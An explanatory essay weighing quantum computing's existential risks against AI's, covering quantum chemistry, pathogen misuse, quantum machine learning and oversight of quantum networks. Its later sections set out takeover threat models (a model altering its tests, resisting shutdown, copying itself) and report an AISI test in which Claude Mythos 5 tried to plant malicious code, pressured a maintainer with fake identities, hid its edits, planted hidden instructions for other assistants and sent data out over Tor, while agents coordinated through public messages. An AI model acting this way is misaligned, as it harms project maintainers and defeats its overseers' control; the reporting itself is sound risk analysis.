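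The most expensive part of the calculation took 2.8 million hours of processor time, or about $115,000 at a typical cloud price. The result relies on extrapolation, so its accuracy isn't strictly guaranteed. Zhai and colleagues calculated that removing the extrapolation from one of their methods would take one of the world's fastest supercomputers about 23 hours, compared with 8.6 hours for the earlier Google design. Kroell and colleagues therefore treat FeMoco as a benchmark for comparing designs, not as proof that quantum computers are better.

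A deeper objection is that a quantum computer needs a good starting state, which may be hard to find. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best simple starting state for FeMoco had a weight of about 1 in 10 million on the ground state. A quantum computer would therefore need some 10 million runs to find the ground state, or about 90,000 years at 3.3 days each. The problem generally gets worse as molecules get larger. If a molecule has 100 similar parts and the starting state has a weight of 90% in each, the total weight is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

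Zhai and colleagues found a better starting state for FeMoco that should need only a few runs, but they found it while solving the problem on ordinary computers. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is typical, because a method good enough to supply the starting state may also be good enough to find the energy. They concluded that evidence for an exponential speedup across chemistry "has yet to be found". Their group included Ryan Babbush of Google and other leading quantum computing researchers.

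Four years later, Kammerlander and colleagues still describe the question as open. Many researchers expect a large speedup for some materials, including some high-temperature superconductors, but nobody has proved it.

In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) assumed that a quantum computer with millions of qubits would cost $7,000 an hour, the price of renting a 36-qubit machine today. Even then, ordinary computers were cheaper for six of the seven molecular models they studied. For one model of a ruthenium catalyst, the quantum computer would take 4.8 days and cost about $800,000 to do a calculation that costs roughly $13 on ordinary processors. To compete, it would have to cost less than 11 cents an hour. The exception was FeMoco, for which the quantum computer would break even at between $721 and $12,114 an hour, depending on how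 they extrapolated the ordinary computer's work.

Quantum computers could still be valuable for their reliability. Koh and colleagues found that one published energy for a drug-processing enzyme was off by about 20 times chemical accuracy, because an ordinary method had settled on the wrong state and appeared to have finished. *Utility-scale quantum computational chemistry* (Castaldo and Reiher, 2026) points out that a quantum computer with enough resources can guarantee the precision of its answer within the chosen model. Quantum computers may also have a larger advantage in simulating how electrons move than in finding their lowest energy.

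Schiffer's second premise is too strong. Quantum simulation will probably help with some difficult molecules and materials, but the evidence does not show that it will make possible a wide range of research that is now impossible.

### The engineered-pandemic scenario

Schiffer's main example is gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus to learn whether it could become more contagious or lethal. The results can help health agencies prepare, but an altered virus could escape from the laboratory. Schiffer suggested that more people might do this research if quantum computers could replace some of the laboratory work. He called the scenario hypothetical and cited a study of why engineering a pandemic is harder than non-experts often suggest, including himself among the non-experts.

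He argued that even a small increase in such a large risk would matter. If Ord's figure of 1 in 30 is right, raising it by 1% would add about 1 in 3,000 to the total existential risk. That is three times the increase in the earlier example, where an existential nuclear war became a tenth more likely. *Quantum Technologies Part Two*, published by INSS at the US National Defense University, similarly warns that quantum simulation may shorten the time needed to discover new molecules, though it treats biological misuse as a longer-term risk than military uses of quantum technology.

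However, a quantum computer cannot calculate most of what makes a pathogen dangerous. A pandemic depends on how easily the pathogen spreads, how it affects the body, how much immunity people have and how they respond to the outbreak, which in turn depend on cells, immune systems and whole populations. The 76-orbital model of FeMoco covers some of the electrons on 22 atoms, while a small virus has about a million atoms, not counting the water around it. Even a perfect simulation of a virus would not show what it does inside a person.

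Researchers could use a quantum computer to simulate a small part of a viral protein, but this is where it has the least to offer. The best candidates for a quantum speedup are molecules like FeMoco, in which the electrons of several metal atoms interact in complicated ways. Lee and colleagues note that many biological molecules don't have such complicated interactions, and that ordinary methods can already simulate fragments of proteins. It is harder to account for the way proteins constantly bend and move in water, because chemists have to average over a vast number of shapes. Quantum computers can help with this too, but Kammerlander and colleagues say the calculations require relatively large computing resources.

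AI already does much of what Schiffer expected quantum simulation to do. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry (NTI, 2025). It learned from protein structures that scientists had measured, and it does not have to solve the equations for the electrons. AI can also learn from measurements of cells and patients, which reflect effects that nobody can calculate from the behaviour of electrons. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes AI tools that speed up the design of drugs and mRNA, and warns that the same tools create severe security risks.

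Design is also only one part of an attack. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides bioterrorism into several stages, and an attacker has to succeed at all of them. If a group already had an 80% chance of completing the design stage, a perfect design tool would multiply its overall chance of success by at most 1.25. A group could skip that stage altogether, because existing pathogens can do great harm without any new technology (Batalis, *Anticipating Biological Risk*, 2024).

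Quantum simulation might still contribute indirectly. For example, researchers could use its results to train AI models of molecules, and those models might later help someone design a pathogen. But this would add little to a danger that depends mainly on AI, biological data and laboratory skill.

### Toxic chemicals and new materials

Toxic chemicals are better suited to quantum simulation, because many are small molecules whose effects begin with a chemical reaction in the body. But ordinary computers already handle small molecules well. In 2022, researchers at an American drug-discovery company reported an experiment in which they set their AI software to favor toxicity instead of avoiding it. The software proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. Governments also developed extremely lethal chemical weapons decades before computers could help design them.

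The main limit on the danger is that chemicals do not reproduce. A pathogen can spread around the world from one infected person, but a chemical attack reaches only the people exposed to what the attacker has made and released. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and a large budget, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. A new poison could be a terrible weapon and still not come close to causing human extinction.

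The scientific case for quantum simulation is probably strongest for materials, since some of the problems that look hardest for ordinary computers involve magnets and superconductors. Better materials could improve weapons, sensors and computers, among other things. But a new material causes harm only through the products people make from it, after years of manufacturing, so it would be at most a distant risk factor. In 2019, a commenter on Scott Aaronson's blog imagined a much more direct danger in which a tiny self-copying machine designed with quantum simulation consumes the world. The commenter thought such a machine was unlikely to be possible and considered a biologist designing a dangerous pathogen more realistic.

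### Vaccines, catalysts and safer experiments

Schiffer also considered how quantum simulation could reduce existential risk. It might help researchers find drugs and vaccines, or catalysts that remove carbon dioxide from the air. It could also make gain-of-function research safer by replacing experiments on live viruses, which can escape, with calculations.

*Can Quantum Computation be used to mitigate existential risk?*, a more optimistic post on an effective altruism forum, suggests that quantum computers could cut drug development from over 15 years to months or weeks, which could be vital in an engineered pandemic. It also proposes using them to analyse risks and improve decisions, but the usual quantum method for this gives only a quadratic speedup.

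The Covid-19 pandemic suggests that faster design would save little time on vaccines. In January 2020, Moderna finalised the design of its vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, building on years of earlier research. US regulators authorised it 11 months later, after trials on tens of thousands of people. A quantum computer could have cut the design time by at most two days. Faster design could save more time on new drugs, because finding a suitable molecule can take years, but drugs also have to go through trials.

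The facts that weaken Schiffer's pandemic scenario also weaken the case for quantum simulation as a defence. If simulation cannot predict what a virus does in the body, it cannot replace many dangerous experiments. Scientists would still want to check important results with real viruses, and quick calculations might give them more ideas to check.

Catalysts are a better example of a possible benefit, since many have metal atoms at their centre. But finding a ground-state energy is only the start of understanding how a catalyst works, as Zhai and colleagues note about FeMoco. The ruthenium catalysts that were so much cheaper to model on ordinary computers are also part of research on turning carbon dioxide into useful chemicals. Schiffer himself did not expect quantum computers to help with climate change in the short or medium term, when most of the cuts in emissions have to happen.

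### Whether irreversible risks should weigh more

One general reply to Schiffer is that stopping technological progress would be dangerous, because humanity may need new technology to survive natural threats such as asteroids. Schiffer answered that this argument supports technology as a whole but not every field. Nuclear fusion, for example, made hydrogen bombs possible, but its peaceful use is not essential because other sources of clean energy exist. A society could restrict a field that did more harm than good and continue with the rest.

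Schiffer also argued that existential risks should count for much more than ordinary benefits, because humanity would get no second chance after a catastrophe. This is persuasive if the benefits are cheaper batteries or higher profits, but it does not settle the matter when the benefit is a lower chance of extinction, which should count just as heavily for the same reason. If quantum simulation added 1 in 10,000 to the risk from engineered pandemics but reduced it by 2 in 10,000 through better treatments, humanity would be safer with it. Schiffer gave no estimate of either effect, and the evidence suggests both are small.

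Aaronson gave a broader defence of the field in *The morality of quantum computing*, a 2019 blog post. A humanities teacher had asked him whether quantum computers would benefit people or bring the world closer to disaster. Aaronson replied that the main benefit would come from simulation, which might help design medicines, batteries, solar cells and ways to capture carbon. He then considered the objection that researchers should drop quantum computing to work on the climate crisis because it is so urgent. He said he sometimes agreed, but that the same reasoning would apply to "almost everyone on earth", including humanities teachers.

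Aaronson made that remark three years before Schiffer's paper, and it was about how people should spend their time, but a similar reply works against Schiffer's general argument. If speeding up technology is dangerous while governance lags, then better microscopes, faster supercomputers, cheaper DNA sequencing and good science teaching are dangerous too. Schiffer could accept this and say that people should examine the most powerful of these first. They would then have to weigh quantum simulation against AI, which speeds up far more kinds of research and is already widely used. In the comments below the post, Aaronson also admitted that nobody could be sure a working quantum computer would have world-changing uses beyond code-breaking.

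### The Collingridge dilemma

Schiffer asked for research on the risks, not a ban on quantum computers. He wanted the research to start early because of a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, too many people depend on the technology to change it easily. For example, cities had grown up around cars before people understood the effects of exhaust fumes.

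The dilemma looks less severe for quantum simulation than for many other technologies. Large quantum computers will be expensive, and most people will use them through a few companies' cloud services, so governments could regulate those companies even after the machines became useful. Export controls already cover some of the hardware. By contrast, anyone with a copy of an AI model can run it on their own computers, and nobody can recall the copies.

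Checking what users do would be harder. A company could require customers to identify themselves and refuse suspicious ones, as many suppliers of made-to-order DNA do. But the quantum computer receives a molecule as a long list of numbers, which may not show what the user wants to know about it or why. Cryptographers have designed methods that let a customer run a quantum calculation without revealing it to the machine's owner. These methods would protect trade secrets but would also hide the work of someone planning a weapon.

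Waiting has also been informative so far. When Schiffer wrote in 2022, FeMoco was a leading example of a molecule too hard for ordinary computers to simulate. Four years later, ordinary computers had matched what researchers hoped a quantum computer would do. Restrictions based on the expectations of 2022 would have targeted a capability that does not depend on quantum computers.

Regular reviews are a reasonable middle course. The OPCW (2026), which enforces the international ban on chemical weapons, has a board of scientific advisers who follow new technology. Its working group on AI issued a final report in March. Reviewers of quantum simulation could watch for a calculation that accurately predicts how a molecule affects living things and that neither AI nor ordinary chemistry software can match. That would be a good reason to consider screening customers, and it would probably happen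 while there were still few quantum computers to supervise.

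## Whether quantum computers would make AI more powerful

Schiffer's other scenario involves misaligned AI, the largest existential risk in Ord's estimates. In it, an AI system needs new scientific knowledge to achieve a harmful goal. At present, such a system would have to pay people to do laboratory work or trick them into doing it. If quantum simulation could replace much of that work, the AI could rent a quantum computer through the cloud, do the research itself and use the results to become more capable.

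An AI with enough money to rent a quantum computer could also rent ordinary processors, which are cheaper for most of the molecules that researchers have compared. It would still need people or machines to make whatever it designed. Renting a quantum computer might also make the AI easier to catch, because only a few companies offer them.

Other writers fear that AI and quantum computers will merge. The best-known warning is a Fortune commentary by Kop and Wadhwa (2023), *How to prevent quantum-A.I. hybrids from taking over the world*. It doesn't explain how a hybrid would take over. It mentions "preventing A.I. from taking over" once, in a list with climate change and equality of opportunity, and the only specific threat it describes is to cybersecurity and privacy. Most of the article recommends principles for responsible research, such as anticipating harm and involving the public.

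*Quantum Event Horizon*, a post on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, predicts that AI agents will become "quantum-AI agents" within three to five years, able to break encryption and run quantum simulations. But an AI on ordinary chips could do both by sending jobs to a quantum computer. That would give it a new tool without making it more intelligent. The AI itself would improve only if quantum computers helped it learn.

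### How quantum machine learning could help

Training an AI model means adjusting a long list of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers fit a set of examples. For the simplest models, the best weights are the solution to a system of linear equations. Large neural networks are more complicated, but most of their computing time goes to multiplying big tables of numbers. Doing this kind of mathematics much faster could be very valuable.

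Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008), in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*, proposed such a method, now known as HHL. It can be followed on two equations:

3x + y = 8 and x + 3y = 0.

The solution is x = 3 and y = −1. HHL finds it by splitting the right-hand side, (8, 0), into parts for which the equations are easy to solve. The left-hand sides multiply x and y by 4 if they are equal and by 2 if they are opposites, such as 1 and −1. The right-hand side is the sum of an equal pair, (4, 4), and an opposite pair, (4, −4). Dividing the first by 4 gives (1, 1), dividing the second by 2 gives (2, −2), and these add up to (3, −1).

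A quantum computer stores the right-hand side as the amplitudes of a superposition, so 40 qubits can hold a trillion numbers. It finds the multipliers with the clock method that chemists would use to measure a molecule's energy. The division is harder, because quantum operations must keep the total probability at 1. The machine uses an extra qubit, and measuring it shows whether the division worked. In this example, it works in at most five of eight attempts.

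The running time of HHL grows roughly as

κ² × log N / ε,

where N is the number of unknowns, ε is the allowed error and κ is the ratio of the largest multiplier to the smallest (2 in the example). A good ordinary method takes about N × √κ steps if each equation has only a few terms. HHL is therefore exponentially faster as N grows, provided κ stays small and the answer need not be very precise.

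### Loading the data and reading out the answer

This speedup doesn't include the time needed to load the data into the quantum computer. Suppose a training set produces a trillion equations with a trillion unknowns, κ is 10, and the allowed error is 1%. Some language models learn from more than 10 trillion words and parts of words. The table assumes that an ordinary processor performs a billion steps a second and a quantum computer performs 10,000. It leaves out constant factors, so the times are rough.

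| Task | Steps or runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the equations on one ordinary processor | 3.2 trillion steps | 53 minutes |
| Solve them with HHL, with the data already loaded | 400,000 steps | 40 seconds |
| Load the right-hand side once | 1 trillion steps | 3.2 years |
| Read out every unknown, even with instant loading | At least 1 trillion runs | 1.3 million years |

The machine also has to load the data again for every run, because measurement destroys the superposition.

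Reading out the answer is slow because HHL leaves it in the amplitudes. In the small example, the final amplitudes are in the ratio 3 to −1, so a measurement gives the first result 90% of the time and the second 10%. A single run gives only one of these results, which does not reveal either amplitude. Harrow and colleagues acknowledged that reading a full solution takes at least N runs, and suggested using HHL to find summary properties, such as whether two solutions are similar. But someone training an AI model usually wants the weights themselves.

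A quantum random-access memory (QRAM) could in theory solve the loading problem. It would hold the data and let a quantum computer look up many entries in superposition. However, it would need hardware for every entry and protection against errors. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) describes QRAM as underdeveloped. The ordinary processors needed to run a QRAM might be able to solve the original problem by themselves.

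κ also matters, because it is often large in machine learning. If κ were 10,000 and N were a billion, HHL's original formula would give 300 billion steps, compared with 100 billion for the ordinary method. Later versions of HHL handle large κ better, but they still have to load the data. Aaronson's 2015 blog post *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* introduced an essay on how hard it is to get genuine exponential speedups from methods based on HHL.

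In their 2026 catalogue, Kammerlander and colleagues still list linear equations among the less mature problems, for which researchers have yet to identify suitable families of hard cases. They place factoring in the more mature group.

### How ordinary algorithms caught up

In 2016, two researchers published a quantum algorithm for recommending products based on what other customers had liked. It seemed exponentially faster than any ordinary method. Ewin Tang, an undergraduate working with Aaronson, tried to prove that no ordinary algorithm could match it. Instead, in 2018, Tang found an ordinary algorithm that nearly matched it.

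The quantum algorithm relied on the customer data already being stored in a special structure that made loading fast. Tang noticed that the same structure would let an ordinary computer pick entries at random, with larger entries more likely to be picked. For the list (3, −1), it would pick the first entry 90% of the time and the second 10%, just as measuring the quantum state would. A fairly small sample of this kind can represent a huge table well if a few broad patterns, such as a taste for horror films, explain most of the data.

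Tang and others later found similar algorithms for sorting data into groups and finding its main patterns. These were slower than the quantum versions, but not exponentially slower. Most of the apparent speedup had come from comparing a quantum computer given specially prepared data with an ordinary computer without it.

Tang's method does not work for every table, and a version that matched HHL in general is unlikely to exist. Harrow and colleagues showed that any quantum calculation can be rewritten as a system of linear equations. An ordinary algorithm that solved all such systems as quickly as HHL could therefore simulate Shor's algorithm and break RSA. The difficulty is finding a useful learning problem that has the right kind of equations and avoids the loading problem.

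### Training signals that vanish

Another approach is to build a neural network out of quantum operations. An ordinary computer chooses settings for a quantum circuit, runs it many times, scores the results and adjusts the settings to improve the score. To adjust them in the right direction, it must measure the gradient, which is how much the score changes when each setting changes slightly.

In many large circuits, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows. Researchers call this a "barren plateau", because the landscape of scores is almost flat. Suppose the gradient halves with every added qubit. At 10 qubits, it would be about a thousandth, and the computer would need around a million runs to distinguish it from random variation. At 50 qubits, it would need about 10³⁰ runs. Even at a million runs a second, that would take more than two million times the age of the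 universe.

Designers can avoid barren plateaus by giving the circuit a simpler structure, but this can also remove the reason for using a quantum computer. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026), a review from Google's AI and quantum divisions, gives the example of quantum convolutional networks, which are modelled on a common type of image-recognition network. Their gradients shrink much more slowly, but ordinary computers can effectively simulate them once they have suitable measurements of the data.

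One exception is a class of quantum models that a Google team proved in 2025 to be both easy to train and hard for ordinary computers to imitate. The team also demonstrated this on hardware. These models generate samples from artificial patterns, and Tomašev and colleagues say the models remain far from practical use.

### The strongest results for quantum learning

The most impressive result so far concerns memory rather than speed. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small quantum computer can perform some learning tasks for which any ordinary computer would need exponentially more memory. The proof doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about which calculations are hard.

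The method uses each piece of data once and then discards it. Suppose the data records a yes or no for each of 1,000 possible inputs, and the machine receives 100,000 random examples, so each input appears about 100 times. Whenever an example is a yes, the machine rotates the amplitude for that input by 1.8 degrees. After 100 rotations, the amplitude has turned by about 180 degrees, which flips its sign, while the amplitudes for the "no" inputs stay the same. The machine has then built a lookup that works on superpositions of inputs.

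Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on real data by classifying IMDb film reviews as positive or negative and by finding the main pattern of gene activity in blood cells. They estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could do tasks for which ordinary methods must store 10,000 to a million times as many numbers. The lower figure is for ordinary methods that also process data as it arrives, and the higher one is for methods that keep all the data. They calculated these results on ordinary computers, not on a quantum machine.

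But a logical qubit costs far more than a stored number. Sixty million numbers, a million times 60, take up about 240 megabytes, a small part of a phone's memory. Loading time still grows with the size of the data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory takes a comparable number of steps and may be faster in practice.

The advantage would matter more for datasets too large to store, such as the output of a particle collider or a large telescope. However, a quantum computer that took in a million numbers a second would need about 32,000 years to process a billion billion of them. Zhao and colleagues think engineers could do much of the loading in parallel. But their tasks use simple statistical models, and nobody has shown a similar advantage in training a large language model.

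Quantum computers have a clearer advantage when the data consists of quantum states, for example from a quantum sensor. *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (Danaci, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which each state encodes a long list of yes-or-no answers in the signs of its amplitudes. The learner has to say whether two answers match, and only the training examples reveal which pairs to compare. A quantum computer can first learn which pairs to compare, then process each new state before measuring it. The competing methods have to measure every state in a fixed way before they know which pairs matter.

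With 30 to 40 noisy qubits, the competing methods would need months or years of measurements to match the quantum computer, even with unlimited ordinary computing power. These figures come from simulations and extrapolation, and Danaci and colleagues call the task "contrived". Today's leading AI systems learn from text, photographs and computer code, which are not quantum states.

Tomašev and two colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found a complete exponential speedup for a specific problem using quantum linear algebra. One of the three, Jarrod McClean, also worked on the memory result. The team suspects that quantum computers will first help AI by supplying training data for ordinary AI models, such as accurate simulations of molecules that are hard to model or measure. This could improve AI for chemistry and materials, but it would do little for an AI system's ability to plan, persuade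 or write software.

### What quantum computing means for AI alignment research

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Moreno disagreed about whether existing alignment research would still be useful if quantum computers became a central part of AI, and in 2019 they wrote a paper to settle the question.

They mainly argued that quantum computers would let AI developers do familiar calculations faster, without introducing a fundamentally different kind of AI. Researchers could then treat a quantum computer as a very fast ordinary one, without needing to understand how it worked. Sevilla doubted that AI would gain more than a quadratic speedup outside contrived problems, and expected even less in practice because quantum searches gain little from running in parallel.

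Sevilla and Moreno also considered the fact that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state or inspect it without disturbing it. They found that this did not contradict any major assumption of alignment research, but they discussed four possible exceptions:

- tripwires, which detect forbidden behaviour and shut the system down
- "adversarial blinding", which keeps certain information from a system
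- "informed oversight", in which a supervisor understands how a system reached its answer
- limits on a system's unintended side effects

A quantum neural network would be harder to oversee than an ordinary one. Researchers can stop an ordinary network at any step, copy its internal numbers and study them for as long as they like. If they stopped a quantum network and measured it, they would get only a little information and destroy the state. They would have to repeat the calculation many times to learn more, and they could not go back to examine a particular state after something had gone wrong.

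When Sevilla posted the paper online, a commenter replied that knowing about quantum computing could help people decide which alignment research to prioritise. Sevilla partly agreed, but saw little point in studying the subject further without some confidence that quantum computers would arrive before transformative AI and become a core component of it.

Neither condition looks likely now. The leading AI systems have advanced greatly since 2019 on ordinary chips, while quantum computers still can't run long error-corrected calculations. The memory result weakens the claim that quantum computers only speed up familiar calculations, since it describes something ordinary computers with limited memory cannot do at all. But that method produces a compact ordinary model, which researchers could copy and inspect. A network that kept its reasoning in a quantum state would be harder to oversee, but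 nobody has found a good reason to build one for general-purpose AI.

### How AI is helping to build quantum computers

AI already helps quantum engineers much more than quantum computers help AI. The best measurements of this help concern decoders, which identify the errors to correct. On a superconducting machine, a decoder has to keep up with about a million rounds of checks a second. Engineers have therefore had to choose between fast decoders that make more mistakes and accurate ones that fall behind.

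*Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction* (Gu, 2026) describes a neural-network decoder, Rapids, that runs on a single programmable chip and takes less than a microsecond per round for a large version of the surface code. The resulting logical error rate is 240 times lower than with existing real-time hardware decoders.

This gain reduces the number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit. A logical qubit in that version of the code takes about 721 physical qubits. If each step up in code size cut the error rate tenfold, a machine with the older decoders would need two or three more steps to match Rapids, which would take 1,057 to 1,249 physical qubits per logical qubit. But designs for code-breaking machines already assume fast and accurate decoding, so Rapids mostly makes their estimates more achievable rather than lowering them.

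AI can also design the decoder's hardware. *AI Chip Design* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that IBM's AI agents cut one decoder's estimated delay by a factor of 52, at a cost of $26. The delay estimate is for a design, not a finished chip in a working quantum computer.

Other researchers use AI to find better error-correcting codes. *OmniQEC* (2026) describes a system in which language models propose codes, discard weak ones with quick tests and run detailed simulations of the rest. The results guide the next round of proposals. With limits of 98 and 240 total physical qubits, the system found codes that outperformed two standard ones. Tomašev and colleagues also describe AI that adjusts a quantum computer's control signals while it runs, using the errors that the checks detect. Small hardware improvements can have a large effect because error correction magnifies them.

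AI can discover quantum algorithms too, as Claude's attack on lattices showed. An AI system might find a quantum learning algorithm that avoids the loading problem, which would change much of the argument above. It might just as well find other classical algorithms like Tang's, which would leave quantum computers with fewer advantages.

### If AI speeds up quantum computing more than the reverse

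If AI speeds up quantum engineering, advances could come sooner than forecasts based on past hardware trends suggest. But AI cannot speed up every part equally. Suppose a code-breaking machine would take ten more years without better AI, with half of that spent on theory and design and half on building and testing hardware. If AI made the theory and design ten times faster, the total would fall to five and a half years. That would still be a serious problem for organisations that had planned on having ten years to replace their cryptography.

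AI could also speed up that replacement by finding and rewriting vulnerable software. It would help less with power stations and vehicles that need new hardware, so the risk from code-breaking could rise even if AI helped attackers and defenders equally with software.

AI that could greatly accelerate quantum engineering would also be powerful enough to raise many of the usual concerns about advanced AI, and it would exist before the machines it helped to build. AI is therefore unlikely to first become dangerous because of a large quantum computer. Restricting quantum computers would do little to slow AI, though slowing AI would probably delay quantum computers. Part of the risk from quantum computing is a consequence of AI progress, so adding the two risks together could count that part twice.

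Tomašev and colleagues hope that the two fields will form a "virtuous cycle", in which AI improves quantum computers and data from quantum computers improves AI. In principle, such a cycle could also make dangerous AI arrive sooner. The size of the effect depends on how much each field speeds up the other. Suppose doubling the power of AI research tools made quantum progress 50% faster, but the resulting quantum computers improved those tools by only 1%. That 1% would then speed up quantum progress by about another 0.5%, and later rounds would add almost nothing. A runaway cycle would require quantum computers to improve AI research far more than anyone has yet shown they can.

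## How the dangers of advanced AI compare

In August 2022, a year before their *Fortune* commentary on quantum-AI hybrids, Vivek Wadhwa and Mauritz Kop argued in *Foreign Policy* that quantum computing was more dangerous than AI. The technology website The Next Web published a reply within days. Both sides made mistakes, and parts of the dispute are now out of date because AI has changed so much.

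### The dispute of 2022

In *Why Quantum Computing Is Even More Dangerous Than Artificial Intelligence*, Wadhwa and Kop called the AI of the time "as self-aware as a paper clip" and noted that it still failed at everyday tasks such as driving. But they considered it dangerous because governments and companies were using it for surveillance, fake videos and autonomous weapons with almost no regulation. They expected quantum computing to be even more powerful, and thought governments were about to repeat the mistake of regulating too little.

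Wadhwa and Kop warned that someone with a quantum computer could read bank records, passwords and private messages, and that China seemed to be ahead in some areas. They also expected quantum computers to speed up AI training. They wanted controls on developers, users and exports, and Cold War levels of protection for patents and trade secrets.

They were wrong to write that quantum computers might try combinations so quickly that they could crack encryption by brute force "almost instantaneously". Brute force means trying every key, and even Grover search is far too slow for that. The real threat comes from Shor's algorithm, which works only on certain public-key systems. Engineers can replace those systems, whereas instant brute force would break every ordinary cipher and leave almost no defence. That November, Congressional Quarterly's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeated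 the claim.

Wadhwa and Kop also wrote that a future quantum internet could carry data faster than light. They cited a Dutch experiment in quantum teleportation, but teleportation can't do this. It transfers the state of a qubit using a pair of linked particles, one at each end. The sender measures the qubit together with the nearer particle and gets one of four results at random. The receiver's particle then needs one of four corrections (one is to do nothing), and the receiver can't tell which without the sender's result. The sender has to transmit that result as two ordinary bits, which travel no faster than light. Until they arrive, measurements of the receiver's particle give random results that carry no message.

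The Next Web's *Counterpoint* (2022) mainly argued that anyone with an internet connection can build and use AI models, while a quantum computer costs millions or even billions of dollars. The writer compared AI to a knife, which almost anyone can use for good or evil, and quantum computing to nuclear fusion, which could do enormous harm but is too expensive for most people. The writer added that the world was already preparing for quantum code-breaking. The reply still accepted that quantum computing was an existential threat, but did not explain how it could end humanity.

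The access argument shows that more people can do harm with AI than with quantum computers, but not that the worst possible harm is greater. Far more people own knives than hydrogen bombs, but hydrogen bombs are the greater danger to humanity. The argument is also weaker for the most capable AI models, which only a few companies can afford to train. A ranking should depend more on what each technology could do, and on whether people could stop it, than on how many people can use it.

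The premise that AI is unintelligent no longer holds. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after Wadhwa and Kop's article appeared, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. Claude has also made discoveries in cryptography. All of this happened on ordinary chips, without the boost that Wadhwa and Kop hoped for from quantum computers.

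Nobody knows whether any AI system is self-aware, but an AI system does not need to be self-aware to be dangerous. A chess program can beat a world champion without being aware of anything.

### Losing control of a misaligned AI

The most widely discussed way AI could cause an existential catastrophe begins with training. Developers reward answers and actions that score well rather than writing a model's goals into it directly, and the model may learn to score well in ways they did not intend. For example, a model rewarded whenever its software passes a set of tests may learn to alter the tests.

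Developers can usually correct faults in a weak AI system. But as models improve, people give them longer tasks, more access and less supervision, because this saves money and competitors are doing the same. A very capable system with the wrong goal would have practical reasons to avoid correction, since almost any goal is harder to achieve after someone switches the system off or retrains it. It would have similar reasons to acquire money and computing power, and to copy itself. If it succeeded, people might no longer be able to stop it.

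Christiano described what an AI takeover would mean in the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026) quotes his definition in *Driverless*: AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards. Even if everyone survived, a permanent takeover could be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost control of its future.

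After a quantum code-breaking attack on banks or power stations, engineers would repair the damage without opposition from the quantum computer itself. A misaligned AI could notice the repairs and work against them. If it were capable enough, it could prevent recovery as well as cause the first disaster.

### Misuse and the concentration of power

An AI that obeyed its user could also help someone cause a catastrophe on purpose. A group that wanted to start a pandemic would have to choose a pathogen, obtain materials, make the pathogen work and release it without being caught. If the group had a 30% chance of success at each of these four stages, its overall chance would be 0.8%. If a general AI assistant raised its chance at every stage to 60%, the overall chance would be 13%, or 16 times as high. A quantum simulation tool that guaranteed success at making the pathogen work, but didn't help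 with the other stages, would raise the overall chance to 2.7%.

The same difference applies to attacks on infrastructure. AI might help an attacker find software flaws, deceive employees, and learn how thousands of different power stations work, the last of which code-breaking cannot do. Such attacks would still need access to the right networks, and a pandemic would have to reach even isolated communities to cause extinction.

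A third danger is that a small group could use AI to take power and keep it. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and on workers, who can go on strike. AI systems that did those jobs would end that dependence. Whoever controlled the most capable systems could use them to win an election or a war, then watch for opponents, and eventually run the economy without most people's cooperation. A regime that nobody could ever overthrow would be the inescapable dystopia that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

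In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This outcome is much milder than permanent dictatorship, since authoritarian governments often fall. Code-breaking could help such a government read its opponents' messages, but the government would still need people to enforce its orders.

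### What Claude Mythos 5 did in July 2026

One recent incident resembles the early steps of the argument about losing control of AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was comparing the hacking skills of seven models by asking each to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

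In its most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then submitted the malicious change and created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the change in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also planted hidden instructions for other programmers' AI assistants.

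The maintainer refused the change. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and stopped every run within an hour. They later found 19 actions outside the rules, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and reused its accounts. The investigation found no resulting harm.

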